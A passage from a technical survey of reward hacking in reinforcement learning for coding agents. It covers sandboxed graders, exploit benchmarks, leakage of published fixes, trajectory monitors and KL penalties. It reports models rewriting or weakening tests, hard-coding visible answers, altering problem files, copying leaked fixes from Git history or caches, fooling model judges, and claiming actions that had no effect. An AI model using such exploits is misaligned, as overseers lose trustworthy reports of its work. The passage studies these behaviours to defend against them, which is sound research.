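SandboxFusion is an open server that runs code in local Docker containers. Thinking Machines' *Replicating DeepCoder with Tinker* uses it by default and gives safe execution as the reason for sandboxing. In *ScaleBox*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a faster system on top of SandboxFusion. It runs many programs at once and runs each program's tests in parallel. In a test with 8,192 Python problems on one 64-core machine, it checked 39 programs per second, compared with 15 for SandboxFusion and 25 for a checker in the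 verl library. On three machines, it checked 62 per second.

These projects mainly give speed, reliability and the safety of the machine as the reasons for their choices. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says Reflection graded Beam's patches in a separate environment for a different reason, to keep changes the model made to its own environment from directly reaching the verifier.

### Correct programs that fail in the sandbox

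Liu and Zhang put reliability first because a grader under heavy load can time out or reach an operating-system limit. A timeout that fails a correct program is a false negative, although they call the resulting errors false positives. A program that needs four seconds on an idle machine may exceed a six-second limit when dozens of others are running. If other rollouts in its group pass, the update makes the correct program less likely.

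When E2B's executor returns an error, the published Open-R1 code gives every rollout in the batch a reward of zero. This can do less harm than a failure that affects only some rollouts. As long as the batch contains complete groups, all the advantages are zero, so the step is wasted but the update doesn't discourage correct programs.

Leaving failed runs out of the update would avoid these false negatives, but it could create the same loophole as masking truncated responses, because a wrong program that crashes the sandbox would go unpenalized. Rerunning the program in a fresh sandbox and scoring it zero if that run also fails seems safer.

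A correct program can also fail because the sandbox differs from the environment the tests were written for. Liu and Zhang recommend checking every dataset in the sandbox before training. *Ring-lite* did this by running known correct solutions in its own sandbox, and kept only the problems, about 14,000, for which at least one solution passed every test.

Comparing a program's output with the expected output causes further errors when a problem has several valid outputs. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues used a language model to classify 34,757 Python problems and found that 14.6% needed more than an exact comparison. On those problems, exact comparison rejected 59% of the correct solutions. Chen and colleagues had removed such problems, but ScaleBox keeps them and has a language model write a special judge, a short program that checks whether an output is valid. The judge runs only if the output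 fails the exact comparison.

Special judges improved training. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 1,200 problems whose reference solutions had failed the exact comparison scored 33.2% on LiveCodeBench with special judges and 27.2% without them. With the full set of 26,000 problems, the gain on the same version of the benchmark was only one point.

In a test on 27 difficult problems, special judges written by DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used to prepare the training data, accepted 90% of correct submissions and 13.5% of wrong ones. Special judges therefore accept many correct submissions that would otherwise be rejected, but they also add false positives. The training experiment did not measure whether the policy learned to exploit the judges.

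### djinn

Djinn contains about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed verifier, and there is also one secure verifier. Some exploits are as simple as adding a particular comment, while others are difficult for the best open coding models. In one exploit, the grader computes the expected outputs from the same input data it gave the program, so the program can change the data to a case it knows how to answer. Disguised hints in the problem descriptions make each exploit discoverable.

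The difference between the rewards from the flawed and secure verifiers gives an estimate of exploitation. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, this gap grew very slowly when Qwen3 models were trained with reinforcement learning. In one run it grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Part of the gap came from ordinary bugs that weak tests missed, rather than from exploits. The models learned exploits quickly only when prompted to look for them.

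The group then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, both Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Blocking only the exploits a model has already used may therefore offer little protection, at least with a model like GPT-OSS that readily looks for others.

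### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed in which the grader has almost no protection. The model has to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can change both. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, while a separate program checks the answer against the original problem to determine exactly whether the model solved it.

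Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to exploit the test. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, a common way to filter such data, but 1.2% of the 15,599 examples passed by cheating.

After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then brought the exploit back in several of them, often within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in more than 96% of their final evaluations. Other models were more resistant, and Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed close to zero.

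When the researchers removed the contaminated examples and repeated the reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems, even though it could still edit the test file. For this model, the fine-tuning data therefore mattered more than access to the grader.

The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model almost always cheated by rewriting the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target in the problem file to a number it could reach. Making the verifier read-only, as Khalifa and colleagues recommend, would block only the first method. To block the second, the grader also has to read the problem from its own protected copy.

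The cheating carried over to ordinary programming. On HumanEval, with up to three tests visible for each problem, a language model judged whether programs that passed those tests had cheated. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of passing programs judged to have cheated rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. These programs hard-coded the visible answers instead of rewriting the tests, so protecting the test file would not have prevented the cheating.

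### Comparisons with and without isolation

No open recipe appears to have compared exploit rates during training with and without an isolated grader, and Khalifa and colleagues did not train with a read-only test file. The argument for isolation in training is therefore based mostly on design reasoning. Its effect on what a policy learns is untested, and the best available evidence comes from models that had already been trained.

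*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks before and after hardening the environment. The hardened version protected files that affected the score, restricted access to other files, checked intermediate steps and parsed outputs more strictly. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while task success was almost unchanged at about 83%. Without the other changes, stricter output parsing and protection of the evaluation together reduced exploits by 41.5%. Restricting file access alone reduced them by 36.9%.

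Zheng, Di and colleagues separated the effects of individual sandbox features. They took 419 known exploits from 178 agent tasks and worked out which ones each feature would have made impossible. For each of four broad kinds of exploit, including reading hidden information and tampering with trusted files, running the verifier in a separate environment removed the exposure in 82% to 95% of affected tasks. Blocking network access and restricting system calls each removed 2%, and limits on time and memory removed none. These features mainly protect the machine and did very little to keep exploits from affecting the verdict. The analysis covers only known exploits and can't show what an agent would have tried next.

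Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested whether running the verifier in a separate sandbox reduces cheating. They had agents attack 102 command-line tasks, then moved each verifier to a new sandbox and copied over the agent's output files, typically including its whole working directory. Claude Opus 5's success rate at cheating fell from 69.9% to 30.1%, while its success rate at honest work stayed about the same. When the model could read the verifier's code, its success rate at cheating fell only from 99.3% to 96.1%.

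Copying so many files left some ways to tamper. In one task, the agent's submitted tests could replace the genuine ones until a later repair limited the copy to the file containing the agent's fix. After further automatic repairs to the verifiers and file-copying rules, Opus 5's two success rates at cheating fell to 12.1% and 63.1%. Separation therefore seems to work better when the grader accepts only the files it needs. Hiding the verifier's code also seems to make exploits harder to find, but this may help less in training, where a policy can find flaws from the reward alone.

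## Hiding the known fix and protecting the grader in repository tasks

In a repository task, an agent repairs a real software project and hidden tests determine the reward. The project's developers have usually published the repair already, so the agent can use its command line to look for it. The agent can also use the command line to alter files that the grader will use later.

In one of Xiaomi's tasks, the agent had to correct a misleading error message that Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, gave when a table was missing a required column. To build a task like this, a pipeline typically splits the developers' published change into the fix and its tests, hides both, and resets the project to the version before the change. When the agent finishes, the grader runs fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old version and pass once the problem is fixed, and pass-to-pass tests, which check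 that existing features still work. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if every test passes. On the Astropy task, *MiMo-V2.6* shows the agent downloading the corrected file from the project's public repository.

### Leaked answers and altered graders

*One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhao from the study of model judges) separates two problems that developers often treat as one. In verifier exploitation, the agent changes the tests, the program that runs them or the state of the machine, so that a wrong patch passes. In solution leakage, the agent recovers the published fix.

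Leakage is harder to measure because the resulting patch may be correct. A check of only the finished code, even with a larger hidden test suite, would accept a correct patch. Counting leaks requires examining the agent's trajectory, which is the record of its commands, edits and network requests. Rewarding a leak teaches the policy to search for answers, which doesn't help with bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

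Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, measured how strongly copying leaked code was associated with reward. They trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on several kinds of tasks at once, including CodeWorld, in which the agent builds a feature from written requirements. In one early run, the agent copied existing code for the feature in 12.33% of all CodeWorld trajectories, but in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. These rates imply that a trajectory with copying was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one without.

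In screening, 2,566 of CodeWorld's 3,104 usable tasks had no success in eight attempts. On a task this hard, a rollout that copies the answer may well be the only one in its group to pass, which gives it the largest advantage a group can produce.

### Removing later history

Git, the version-control system that most of these projects use, stores every recorded version of the code. A copy downloaded today therefore includes versions written after the task's starting point, and switching the files back to the old version leaves the later ones on disk. Zhao and colleagues found agents in unrestricted pilot runs listing the full history, reading later versions, reconnecting to the original repository and searching code-hosting sites for the fix.

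Zhao and colleagues' clean-up resets the project to its starting version and deletes other branches, tags for later versions, and links to the original repository. It then erases Git's record of recent positions and purges stored data that nothing refers to, because deleting a branch removes only its label and an agent could still find the contents. Training tasks keep tags for earlier versions because some projects derive their version number from them and would not build otherwise. For their main evaluation set, they delete all tags. If the clean-up fails, they discard the episode.

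Xiaomi also keeps commit history only up to the starting version. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes removing every commit made after the original change was proposed.

### Blocking the network

An agent can still download the later history after it is removed from the repository. It can also install a newer release of the package, as in the earlier pytest case. Xiaomi blocks both by isolating each container from the network, and it also tells the agent not to retrieve existing solutions. The Qwen team turns off the network for tasks that do not need it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* also covers controlled network access for its sandboxes.

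Other projects leave the network open. Zhao and colleagues' protocol lists no network block and relies on finding downloads in the trajectory afterwards. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave its agent unrestricted network access during an analysis of the agent's attempts to cheat.

Blocking the network stops an agent from downloading packages, so the ones it needs must already be on disk. Xiaomi stores the third-party packages that a project needs to be rebuilt offline, but these can also contain a copy of the fix.

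Another solution is to use tasks with no published fix. FrogNano, a 4-billion-parameter coding agent from Microsoft, trained on about 1,500 synthetic tasks. A language model started from real projects and wrote each problem, its fix and its hidden tests. Kim and colleagues generated tasks this way to match the difficulty to the current policy, so the protection seems to be a side effect. It is probably strong, since an agent searching the original repository would usually find no fix for a newly invented problem. However, the language model can still write weak tests.

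### Deleting other copies of the code

Some leaks come from building the environment. Before using a task, a pipeline usually applies the real fix to confirm that it passes the tests, and this can leave behind compiled files or logs that contain the fix. Installing the project can also put a second copy of its code elsewhere on the machine.

Zhang and colleagues found agents recovering code from build folders, duplicate source folders, packaged archives and package-manager caches. In one case, the agent copied the missing feature from a parallel source folder, then repaired the resulting import errors. The researchers removed the leaks they identified, including Git history that exposed fixes. They give no rate for the cleaned environments, so it is unclear how far the rate fell from 12.33%.

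Xiaomi removes build logs, test output, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that may contain the answer, including caches outside the project folder. A "hack agent" then searches each prepared environment for any remaining leaks. The agent starts with examples of leaks from early experiments and also looks for new kinds.

The hack agent found many routes that Xiaomi had never seen during training and that its clean-up did not cover. Xiaomi closed them and ran the agent again, repeating the process as new checks exposed further weaknesses, until the agent could not find a successful exploit in any environment.

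During the final training runs, the share of trajectories with confirmed hacking stayed below 2% for both MiMo models. At about 25,000 rollouts per step, that could still mean nearly 500 confirmed cases per step. There is no comparable figure for a run without the clean-up. Xiaomi had also previously trained the model on examples of its own cheating, rewritten so that it recognised the mistake and returned to the task, and it cancelled the reward for confirmed cheats during the run. The low rate could come from any of these three measures.

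Rare leaks matter because these runs are large. Beam's training produced more than 100 million rollouts, according to its technical report. In a run of that size, a shortcut that appears in one rollout in 10,000 would appear about 10,000 times.

### Discarding test edits and replaying the patch

None of these measures protects the grader. An agent can make a wrong patch pass by changing a test, and the simplest defence is to ignore the change. When Kim and colleagues grade a submission, they discard the agent's edits to any file that the hidden tests will replace, then install the hidden versions.

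Replacing test files protects only the files that are replaced. A project usually has many other test files, some of which contain the pass-to-pass tests, and the agent's edits to them remain. If a patch breaks an existing feature, the agent could weaken the test that would have revealed the problem. Kim and colleagues therefore treat weakening a replaced test as an ineffective attempt, and weakening any other existing test as one that might work.

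Zhao and colleagues use a broader defence and never grade in the environment where the agent worked. They extract the agent's source changes as a patch, remove binary content and files left over from running the code, and start a fresh sandbox from the original image. They reset the project, apply the patch, and only then add and run the hidden tests. Changed settings, altered packages and programs left running stay in the old sandbox. Zhang and colleagues restore protected test files before grading their repair tasks, and for CodeWorld they apply the patch in an isolated environment.

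Limiting the patch to source changes matters because it transfers much less than the agent's whole working directory. In the command-line experiments described in the previous section, that whole directory moved to the verifier's separate sandbox, which is partly why many exploits still worked. A source-only patch doesn't prevent leakage, though, because a copied fix also passes in a fresh sandbox.

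Kim and colleagues still found some attempts at cheating in FrogNano, although grading gave them little chance of success. They used simple rules to flag 546 of 2,499 trajectories as suspicious, then had three language models vote on those. The vote confirmed 31, or 1.2% of all trajectories. Other figures in the paper put confirmed attempts at 2.5% and 3.07%. The most common attempt was to weaken a test that the grader would replace anyway.

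Kim and colleagues found no attempt that succeeded, but they judged this by whether each attempt could plausibly have changed the reward, and did not regrade the patches with the suspicious edits removed. Across checkpoints, confirmed attempts stayed at or below 3% while the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.1% to 61.5%. The attempts neither died out nor spread, as one would expect of a behavior that training did not reward. A larger model might search more effectively, especially with network access.

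### Auditing the trajectory

An audit can detect a leak that the other safeguards missed. Zhao and colleagues scan the full trajectory for searches of the target repository, downloads of its code and requests for the exact version that contains the fix. A trajectory with confirmed retrieval scores zero. In evaluation, the task still counts toward the average, so cheating lowers the reported score instead of removing a hard task from the calculation.

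Scanning for commands alone produces many false alarms, because developers and agents often read a project's history to find out when a bug appeared. Only 5.7% of the trajectories that FrogNano's rules flagged were attempts at cheating.

After removing later repository history and turning off most network access, the Qwen team used an automated review to look for seven kinds of behavior in its training rollouts. *The Verification Horizon* reports how often each behavior occurred and how often the rollouts containing it passed the tests.

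| Behavior | Share of rollouts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| (All rollouts) | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Shaping the patch for the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving a stored or published solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
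| Looking up the fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |

The first five behaviors depend on flaws in the environment, and rollouts that used them passed less often than average. The Qwen team takes this as a sign that cleaning had reduced the advantage these behaviors gave. That may be right, but there are no figures from before the cleaning, and agents may use these behaviors mainly when they are stuck. If a shortcut raised the pass rate on a hard task from 20% to 40%, rollouts that used it would still pass less often than average.

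The same difficulty affects the result for retrieved solutions. If agents look for the answer mainly on hard tasks, the true advantage of retrieving it is larger than the 12 points in the table. Rollouts with retrieved solutions were rare, but they made up about 5% of all successes.

Badly written tasks could make leaks even more valuable. The Qwen team found tasks whose descriptions referred to private discussions, and tests that required solutions to reproduce a typo from the original code. An agent has almost no chance of passing such a test honestly, but can pass easily if it finds the published fix. The team built a judge that explores each environment and checks whether the description is clear and the tests match it. When given examples and the real fix, the judge assessed the tests with 76% precision and 87% recall against human labels. Training on the filtered tasks improved scores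 on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. The team did not measure whether it also reduced cheating.

### Training with and without a monitor

The Qwen team then compared reinforcement learning with and without a trajectory monitor. The monitor checks each rollout for suspicious patterns on a list, such as opening the original change or querying the version that contains it, and penalizes rollouts that match. Periodically, a reviewing agent reads new trajectories, especially ones that passed or triggered the monitor, and adds any recurring shortcut to the list.

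Without the monitor, a growing share of the policy's successes relied on shortcuts. The ordinary pass rate could keep rising while the rate of success without shortcuts fell sharply late in training. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and its first row is the sum of successes with and without shortcuts.

| Share of rollouts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
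| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Used a detected shortcut, whether or not they passed | 37.8% | 1.3% |

The monitored model scores 7.7 points lower on the tests alone, so a project that compared only benchmark scores would have chosen the model that cheated. The difference is larger on SWE-bench Verified, where the ordinary pass rate fell from 77.8% to 65.7% while the rate of success without a detected shortcut rose from 36.5% to 65.0%.

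Some of the 20-point rise in clean successes could reflect ability that the unmonitored model already had but did not use. That model may have been able to solve many of the tasks on which it took a shortcut, and all of those tasks count as failures in the second row.

As in Tarek and Beheshti's medical experiments, the same detector supplied both the training penalty and the final count, so the fall from 28.6% to 0.6% shows that the listed shortcuts nearly disappeared but can't rule out others. An independent review of a sample of the "clean" successes would help find them. Updating the list during training makes it harder for a new shortcut to last if the reviewing agent recognises it.

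### Which closures worked and which moved the search

Repository tasks are a good place to look for exploits that move to a new source when one is blocked, because the same answer exists in many places. Each safeguard reliably removes one source of the answer, and what the agent does next depends on whether another remains.

Replacing the graded tests comes closest to ending an exploit, because the grader uses only its own version of those files, whatever the agent writes in them. Replaying the patch in a fresh sandbox likewise keeps altered packages and running programs from affecting the result. FrogNano's agent kept trying to weaken graded tests but gained nothing. Its only remaining way to cheat was through test files that the grader did not replace, and Kim and colleagues found no case where this worked.

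Purging a version from Git history removes it from the repository's record, but it may survive in a cache, a build folder or a newer release online. The best evidence that agents then look elsewhere comes from Xiaomi's hack agent, which repeatedly found new routes after the known ones had been closed. It was instructed to find exploits, so its persistence is better evidence of what the environments still contained than of what an ordinary policy would do. The Qwen results are closer to ordinary training. After the team had removed later history and most network access, some rollouts still obtained solutions and passed more often than average. Without a monitor, the share of successes that relied on shortcuts grew.

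The exploit therefore most likely moved to other sources as each one was closed, but none of these projects tracked a single policy through successive closures. The agents may have been using the other sources all along. A direct test would train copies of the same policy in four versions of the same tasks: one with every source open, one without later history, one that also blocks the network, and one that also removes stored copies. If retrieval from caches rose when the network was blocked, that would show the exploit had moved. The same reviewer should count every kind of retrieval in all four versions, because counting only history searches would make removing the history look like a success even if the agents had switched to another source.

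An agent that can't find the answer anywhere is still rewarded for passing, so it may try to exploit the grader through its patch. Xiaomi's audits found that policies trained without its online grader increasingly wrote code meant to raise the chance of passing. They added branches for cases that the task did not mention, suppressed errors, relaxed validation and changed settings only for the evaluation. *MiMo-V2.6* gives no counts. Because these changes are part of the submitted code, replaying the patch in a fresh sandbox does not remove them.

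### The case against relying on one reward

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward can keep working as a policy improves. A good reward has to be practical to use at scale, close to what the user wants, and hard to exploit. The Qwen team argues that most existing methods meet only two of these criteria. Tests are practical at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they check only a small part of what a user wants. Model judges are also practical at scale and can consider more of what a user wants, but a stronger policy can learn to fool them. Expert reviewers are good at judging what a user wants and hard to fool, but they cost too much for millions of rollouts.

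In web-page design, for example, a judge first scored pages from their code and screenshots, and the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer styling and script code. The team replaced this judge with one that operates the page in a browser and scores what happens. Output length then stayed stable and test scores were higher.

Zhang and colleagues had to repair a reward several times in one run. In their office tasks, the language model used as part of the grader was too lenient about invalid tool calls. One trajectory earned the full reward even though the system had rejected 90 of its calls over 144 turns. Two steps later, all 256 office trajectories used for training contained rejected calls, and the reward collapsed.

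They went back to the checkpoint from step 70 and subtracted 0.1 for each malformed call, but performance deteriorated again at step 146. Shorter limits on each attempt delayed the next collapse only until step 187. Finally, they restarted from step 170 and ended an attempt with zero reward at its first malformed call, and training stayed stable to step 270. They also stopped giving credit for actions that the agent claimed to have taken but that had no visible effect.

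The Qwen team goes further and calls reward hacking an inevitable result of optimising an imperfect measure for long enough. These cases show only that, each time, the developers found a specific weakness and a repair that held for the rest of the reported run. A repair may last if it removes all reward for the exploit, as replacing the graded tests does. If it depends on a list of known shortcuts, someone has to keep reading trajectories and updating the list.

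## Keeping, shrinking or removing the KL penalty

The reference model in a KL penalty is usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Developers used the penalty routinely when rewards came from learned models, and many open recipes have since removed it. The penalty limits how far the verifier's rewards can move the policy from the reference model, whether those rewards are right or wrong, but it doesn't make the verifier more accurate.

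### The objective and its optimum

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. For a policy π and a reference π_ref, it is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference rarely produces. With a penalty of weight β, training maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

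For each prompt x, the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. This follows from rewriting the objective for one prompt as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*.

If the reward is 1 or 0, the optimum therefore multiplies the probability of every accepted output by exp(1/β) and then rescales. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, derives from this that the log-odds of passing rise by 1/β on every prompt, and that no output can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model.

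The KL penalty's strength depends only on the ratio of β to the reward, so it can differ greatly between recipes with the same β. Tülu 3 gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer, so its β of 0.05 is equivalent to 0.005 with a reward of 1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards also weakens the penalty, because it enlarges only the reward term. When one rollout in eight passes, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division makes the reward term about three times as large. This may explain a result in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), where using both a strong penalty and this division required about as much extra training as using neither.

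### Why preference-based training needed the term

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model learns from comparisons between outputs, often sampled from the initial policy. Its scores are most reliable for similar outputs, and the KL penalty keeps the policy near them. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as the penalty's coefficient, β, shrank. Low values did much less harm with a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

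Even there, the penalty may have had little more effect than stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) scored policies with a separate "gold" reward model, which it treated as ground truth. The penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. It only made the score level off sooner, although, according to the paper, this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

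A rule-based verifier seems to remove the original reason for the KL penalty, because an answer key does not become less accurate as the policy changes. Dr. GRPO's developers dropped the penalty for this reason. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also sets β to zero, citing earlier findings that the penalty can be harmful when the reward signal is exact. But exploits exist only where the reward is not exact, so this reasoning does not cover the cases where a safeguard is needed.

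### What the optimum does to an exploit

Suppose the reference model solves a problem honestly in 20% of its attempts and uses an exploit in 0.1%, and the verifier rewards both. The optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 200 to 1 for any β. The exploit makes up 0.001/0.201, or 0.5%, of rewarded outputs, the same share as before training.

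On a hard problem, the same exploit may face much less competition. If the honest probability is 0.01%, the exploit makes up 0.001/0.0011, or 91%, of rewarded outputs, and no value of β changes that either. What β changes is how much of the policy's total output earns a reward:

| Share of all outputs | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problem, honest | 20% | 40% | 99.5% |
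| Ordinary problem, exploit | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Hard problem, honest | 0.01% | 0.03% | 9% |
| Hard problem, exploit | 0.1% | 0.3% | 91% |

At β = 0.05, the multiplier is exp(20), or about 485 million, so the penalty hardly restrains the policy. At β = 1, the multiplier is only 2.7, which keeps the exploit rare on the hard problem, but the policy also fails the ordinary problem more than half the time. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* describes a β of 1 as far above common values in RLVR, such as 0.04.

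The ratio stays fixed only if the two outputs earn the same reward. If a length term lowers the honest solution's reward to 0.9 while a short exploit still earns 1, the optimum multiplies the exploit's odds relative to the honest solution by exp(0.1/β). That factor is 7.4 at β = 0.05 and 1.1 at β = 1. A stronger KL penalty does help here, because it weakens the effect of every difference in reward.

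If the verifier accepts every correct output, no wrong output can get a larger multiplier than a correct one, so the optimum under a KL penalty of any strength is at least as accurate as the reference model. The verifier behind the "python" collapse did accept every correct output, so the collapse must have come from the path that training took, not from the optimum. A penalty might have helped by pulling the policy back toward the reference model.

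Moya and colleagues show that in an idealised training run that starts at the reference model, the KL divergence never exceeds (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the reference's probability of passing the verifier. The exploit's probability can change by at most the square root of half the divergence. This bound is too loose to be useful at ordinary settings. With p₀ = 0.2, it guarantees a change of at most 10 percentage points only if β is at least 40, and at β = 40 the optimum raises the odds of a reward by only 2.5%. The bound also limits only the size of the change, so the exploit can still become more common.

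### Why real runs end somewhere else

Real runs stop well short of the optimum. On the hard problem above, a group of eight rollouts has a 0.9% chance of containing any rewarded output. Training would usually need about a hundred such groups before there was anything to reinforce, even though nearly all of the policy's outputs would earn a reward at the optimum given by the formula.

Training also adjusts weights that all prompts share, whereas the formula treats each prompt separately. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) measured the effect of this sharing on a task small enough to compute the probability of every output. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a verifier that also accepted one wrong answer to each problem. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of a problem's rewarded outputs on average.

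When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, that share fell to 2.5%. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, it rose to 16.0%, but results varied so much between seeds that the rise could be noise. With GRPO's usual sampling, however, the shared wrong answer's share rose by 66 percentage points. An answer's probability falls with every problem that rejects it and rises with every problem that accepts it. When the researchers gave each problem a separate copy of the network, the difference between shared and separate wrong answers disappeared.

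Adding a KL penalty pulled the policy back toward the original mix. For the separate wrong answers, raising β to 0.3 returned their share to its starting level and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only if training would otherwise make the mix worse, which is more likely for an exploit that works on many tasks, such as editing a test file. Li and colleagues' model has only about 100,000 parameters and was taught the wrong answers beforehand, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

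### What the recipes chose

Tülu 3 took its objective from preference-based training and kept the KL penalty. Its developers tried values of β from 0.1 to 0.01 on each type of task, and as low as 0.001 in some tests on grade-school mathematics. The final 8-billion-parameter model used 0.05. With a lower β, the policy moved further from its starting point, and its average score across all benchmarks usually fell. The developers call this decline over-optimisation. In one set of runs, however, the policy that moved furthest had the highest average.

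Some of these runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, compared with 87.6% for the released model, but did worse on other benchmarks. This is a good reason to keep a penalty in a general-purpose model, but only indirect evidence about exploits, because a model can get worse at other tasks without exploiting a verifier. The developers also show over-optimised responses to prompts with constraints, such as a required number of words. These are closer to exploits, because the verifier checks whether a response meets the constraints, not whether it answers the request.

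DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO and *Nemotron-Cascade* all removed the KL penalty. DAPO argues that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so restricting that movement is unnecessary. Open-Reasoner-Zero and Dr. GRPO also removed the penalty to save the memory and computation needed to run a reference model. None of these reasons concerns exploits.

Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty from Olmo 3's training to allow freer updates, and report that this did not cause over-optimisation or make training unstable. However, they give no count of exploits. The 32-billion-parameter models showed few shortcuts in the puzzle tests described earlier, so any harm there was small. Harm may be easier to detect in instruction-following. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares Olmo 3 checkpoints from before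 and after RLVR by measuring how likely their responses are under the earlier checkpoint, given the request alone. A response that satisfies the constraints but ignores the request should score badly on this measure.

ProRL, NVIDIA's recipe for unusually long training runs, kept the penalty but periodically replaced the reference with the current policy. This stops the penalty from growing until it outweighs the reward. Each reset allows the odds of an accepted output to rise by another factor of exp(1/β) at the optimum, so the optimum after k rounds is the same as with a penalty of β/k and no resets. A reset also makes any exploit the policy has learned part of the new reference. If exploits account for 30% of rewarded outputs at the reset, the penalty pulls the policy toward keeping that share.

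ByteDance's *StructVRM* (2025), a recipe for reasoning about images and text, is one of the few that give exploits as the reason for their KL penalty. It sets β to 0.00001 on general prompts to prevent reward hacking, and to zero on verifiable prompts to allow more exploration. With a reward of about 1, a β of 0.00001 barely changes the optimum. The recipe also seems to remove the penalty for some answers graded by a trained model, even though policies in other projects have learned to fool such judges. Its ablations remove the judge or the reinforcement learning, but not the penalty.

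### Separating harmless removal from a useless penalty

A project that removes the KL penalty and sees no problem has learned only that its run did not need one. The verifier may have had few weaknesses, or the run may have ended before the policy found them. For example, the leaky-suite runs used no KL term, and wrong programs did not become more common. To test whether a penalty helps, a project needs a verifier that the policy exploits, paired runs with and without the penalty, and an oracle reward.

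*AGPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with three values of the KL penalty coefficient, β, and found that zero gave the best single-attempt accuracy on all five mathematics benchmarks. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy was 77.2% without the penalty and 76.3% with a β of 0.001. However, performance without the penalty declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps. The comparison did not measure reward exploits, so it can't show whether they contributed to that decline.

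Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, come much closer to the test that is needed. They trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, once with a rule-based reward and once with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge. A rule-based check of the final answers served as the oracle. The table gives true accuracy on the test questions:

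| Training | Rules, 0.5B model | Rules, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge had the correct answer. The judge's scores rose while the larger model's true accuracy fell almost to zero. With the penalty, the larger model's accuracy reached 55.5%, so the penalty probably reduced the exploit. But the larger model had only one run with the penalty and one without, and the smaller model's gain of 3.5 points was within the variation between its three seeds.

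When the rules were harder to exploit, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 points and left the larger model's almost unchanged. Ackermann and colleagues took β from their preference-based experiments and did not tune it for mathematics, so a different value might have lowered accuracy less or prevented more exploits.

The penalty probably protected against the exploit by slowing the policy's movement toward it during its limited training. If so, the protection might fade in a longer run. The formula for the optimum does not explain the protection, because the judge could award up to 2 for correctness, and with a β of 0.05 the optimum would still give nearly all the probability to the highest-reward outputs.

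### Penalising steep gradients instead

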